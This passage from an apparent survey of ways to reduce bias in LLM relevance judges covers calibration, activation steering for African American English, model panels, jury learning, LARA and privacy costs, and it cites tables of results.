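A remedy for one bias may leave others in place. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measured errors in groups of answers defined by position, length, the model family that wrote them, and combinations of these. On one dataset, a method designed to correct position bias had the lowest error for position (6.1%), but its error over all the groups was 11.7%. The new method, CaLLM, brought the combined error down to 7.3%, and it also reduced errors in groups that the researchers hadn't specified. These were groups of answers, not people, but a judge adjusted for a dialect could similarly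 still fail older people who speak it.

### Correcting internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied it to six open models in four steps:

1. Run 7,000 tweets in African American English and their standard translations through the model, and average the difference between their activations. This gives a "dialect direction" for each layer.
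2. Disrupt the dialect words with random noise, then restore one layer at a time to find the four layers that matter most for continuing the text in dialect.
3. Choose the strength of the correction on 1,000 other pairs.
4. Add the dialect direction to those four layers whenever the model runs.

new activations = old activations + strength × layer's weight × dialect direction

The method's main purpose was to make models continue dialect text in dialect, but it also affected whether they labelled tweets positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test pairs in which both versions received the same label.

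| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 78 | 86 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79 | 83 | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51 | 56 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 55 | 57 | 63 |

Llama and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their label even between two dialect versions of the same tweet, so some of the original disagreement was not about dialect. Steering still raised agreement by 4 to 10 percentage points on tweets that speakers judged natural and whose labels stayed the same between dialect versions.

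Steering also outperformed prompting, and scores on general knowledge and maths tests changed by no more than 2.5 points. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative, because the fine-tuned models were trained to continue text in the right dialect, not to label it. Agreement between versions also doesn't mean that the labels are right, since a model that called every tweet neutral would reach 100% agreement.

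Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, steered judges that score answers from 1 to 10. When a misleading cue had lowered a score, subtracting that cue's direction brought the score close to its original level. Subtracting a different cue's direction had less than half the effect, so a company would probably need a separate direction for each bias. Xu and colleagues present steering as a way to find causes, not as a remedy. Their test of social identity used labels such as "an extremist", which is a poor stand-in for an underrepresented group.

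Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

### Panels of models

A panel averages the scores of several models or takes a majority vote. As with human assessors, voting removes independent mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose nine models each miss 30% of a group's relevant documents, including 20% that all nine miss. If their other mistakes are independent, a majority vote still misses that 20%, even with more such models on the panel.

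Whether a panel helps therefore depends on whether its members share the bias. Reward models disagreed about whether tweets in dialect or standard English deserved higher scores, so averaging their scores could cancel some of that difference. In the 23-language experiment, both prompted judges and reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, so a panel of those models would keep much of that bias. Mixing model families should also weaken judges' preference for systems similar to themselves.

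### Choosing a jury

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for cases where people disagree about the right label. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The user then decides what kinds of people should sit on the jury, and the system combines the predicted votes of annotators who fit that description.

With jury learning, a jury of eight British and four American assessors would probably accept soccer pages for the query "football results", while a jury of four British and eight American assessors would probably reject them. The disagreement stays visible, and a company can report how its search system performs under each jury. Jury learning is therefore one of the few remedies aimed directly at perspective gaps.

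The jurors need to be real annotators with enough labels to learn from, because demographics alone poorly predict how one person will rate a text. A jury of invented people described only by race and age could also bring back the stereotypes that demographic profiles produced.

Letting users choose the jury also lets a company try several and report the one that makes its product look best. Choosing the jury before seeing the results, as in a validation study, would prevent this.

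### Sending doubtful items to assessors

LARA, the method from *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, has people label the documents the judge is least certain about, then uses those labels to correct the judge's labels for the rest. Takehi and colleagues compared it with simpler ways of using the same number of human labels. The table shows Kendall's tau between each method's ranking and the ranking from a full set of human labels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and people labelling one document in 64.

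| Method | TREC-7 | TREC-8 | Robust04 | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, from the top of each system's results | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.771 |
| Model only | 0.861 | 0.788 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Model, with people labelling random documents | 0.861 | 0.789 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| Model, with people labelling its least certain documents | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| LARA | 0.903 | 0.882 | 0.951 | 0.953 |

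On TREC-7 and TREC-8, most of the improvement came from correcting the model's probabilities. Having people judge uncertain documents without that correction raised tau by less than 0.01. On the other two collections, the model already ranked systems well, and LARA improved the rankings only slightly. With LARA, one system in TREC-8 still ranked 50 places too low, compared with 99 under the model alone.

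LARA's correction could leave a gap in error rates between groups unchanged, because it depends only on the judge's probabilities and not on who wrote the document. Suppose the judge gives many documents a 20% chance of relevance, but 15% of those in standard English and 60% of those in dialect are actually relevant. If nine-tenths of the documents are in standard English, 19.5% of the whole set is relevant. The correction would then barely change the 20% estimate, and LARA would label all the documents irrelevant. A separate correction for dialect would label the dialect documents relevant, but it would need enough human labels from that group.

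A judge's activations may also help find doubtful items. Xu and colleagues trained a simple detector on these activations to predict when a cue would lower the judge's score by at least a point. They tested it on three benchmarks not used in its training. In comparisons between an affected and an unaffected answer, the detector gave the affected one a higher risk 82% of the time, versus about 63% for a language model that read only the text. A more complex detector did better on familiar material but worse on the new benchmarks. None of the cues was a dialect, so a company would have to train and test a new detector before using it to choose which dialect documents assessors should see.

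### Costs for the groups concerned

Many of these remedies require knowing which group a text or person belongs to. Reweighting needs this information only during training, so volunteers can supply it. Rewriting, separate corrections and language-specific cut-offs require guessing the dialect or language of each new text. If a company stores those guesses with search histories, it may create a record of users' likely race or origin. It can reduce this risk by discarding each guess once the judge has graded the text.

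Jury learning raises a different privacy problem, because it stores how individual people judge. Age, gender and dialect together may be enough to identify someone in a small pool of assessors.

Speakers may also object to a remedy that treats their language as something to correct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other research in which they wanted to choose when a model used their dialect.

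The same study relied on just three native speakers, who each checked 2,000 examples on four questions, or 8,000 judgments per person. Some of the tweets contained slurs. The researchers included the speakers as co-investigators, but none of the three came from the South. LARA would reduce the number of labels such assessors have to provide, but it would leave them with the hardest documents. A fair budget has to cover the extra time and more assessors to share the work.

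### Which remedies suit which bias

| Kind of bias | Remedies that can address it | Evidence so far | Main way they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Fuller information needs, LARA, panels | Relevance labels for the first two, but no results by user group | Models share the same mistakes |
| Group error gap linked to dialect | Rewriting, fairness instructions, matched-pair training, steering, in-group labels with new weights | Dialect tests of the first four, on tasks other than relevance | Rewriting changes the meaning, or both versions get the same wrong label |
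| Group error gap linked to identity cues | Hiding the cues, balanced training examples | Identity statements change many verdicts, but no separate results for training against them | The cue was relevant to the need |
| Scale shift | Separate cut-offs or corrections, in-group labels | Cut-offs reduced gaps between languages for translated answers | Real differences in quality look like bias |
| Perspective gap | Information needs with in-group examples, jury learning | Individual annotators' ratings are partly predictable, but demographics add little | The chosen examples or jurors don't represent the group |
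| Preference for similar systems | Mixed panels, human labels for the leading systems | Judges often favour related models | The panel's models are too alike |
| Preference for length, position or style | Training against cues, CaLLM | Fewer errors on pairs of answers, not tested on user groups | Too much training weakens general judgment |
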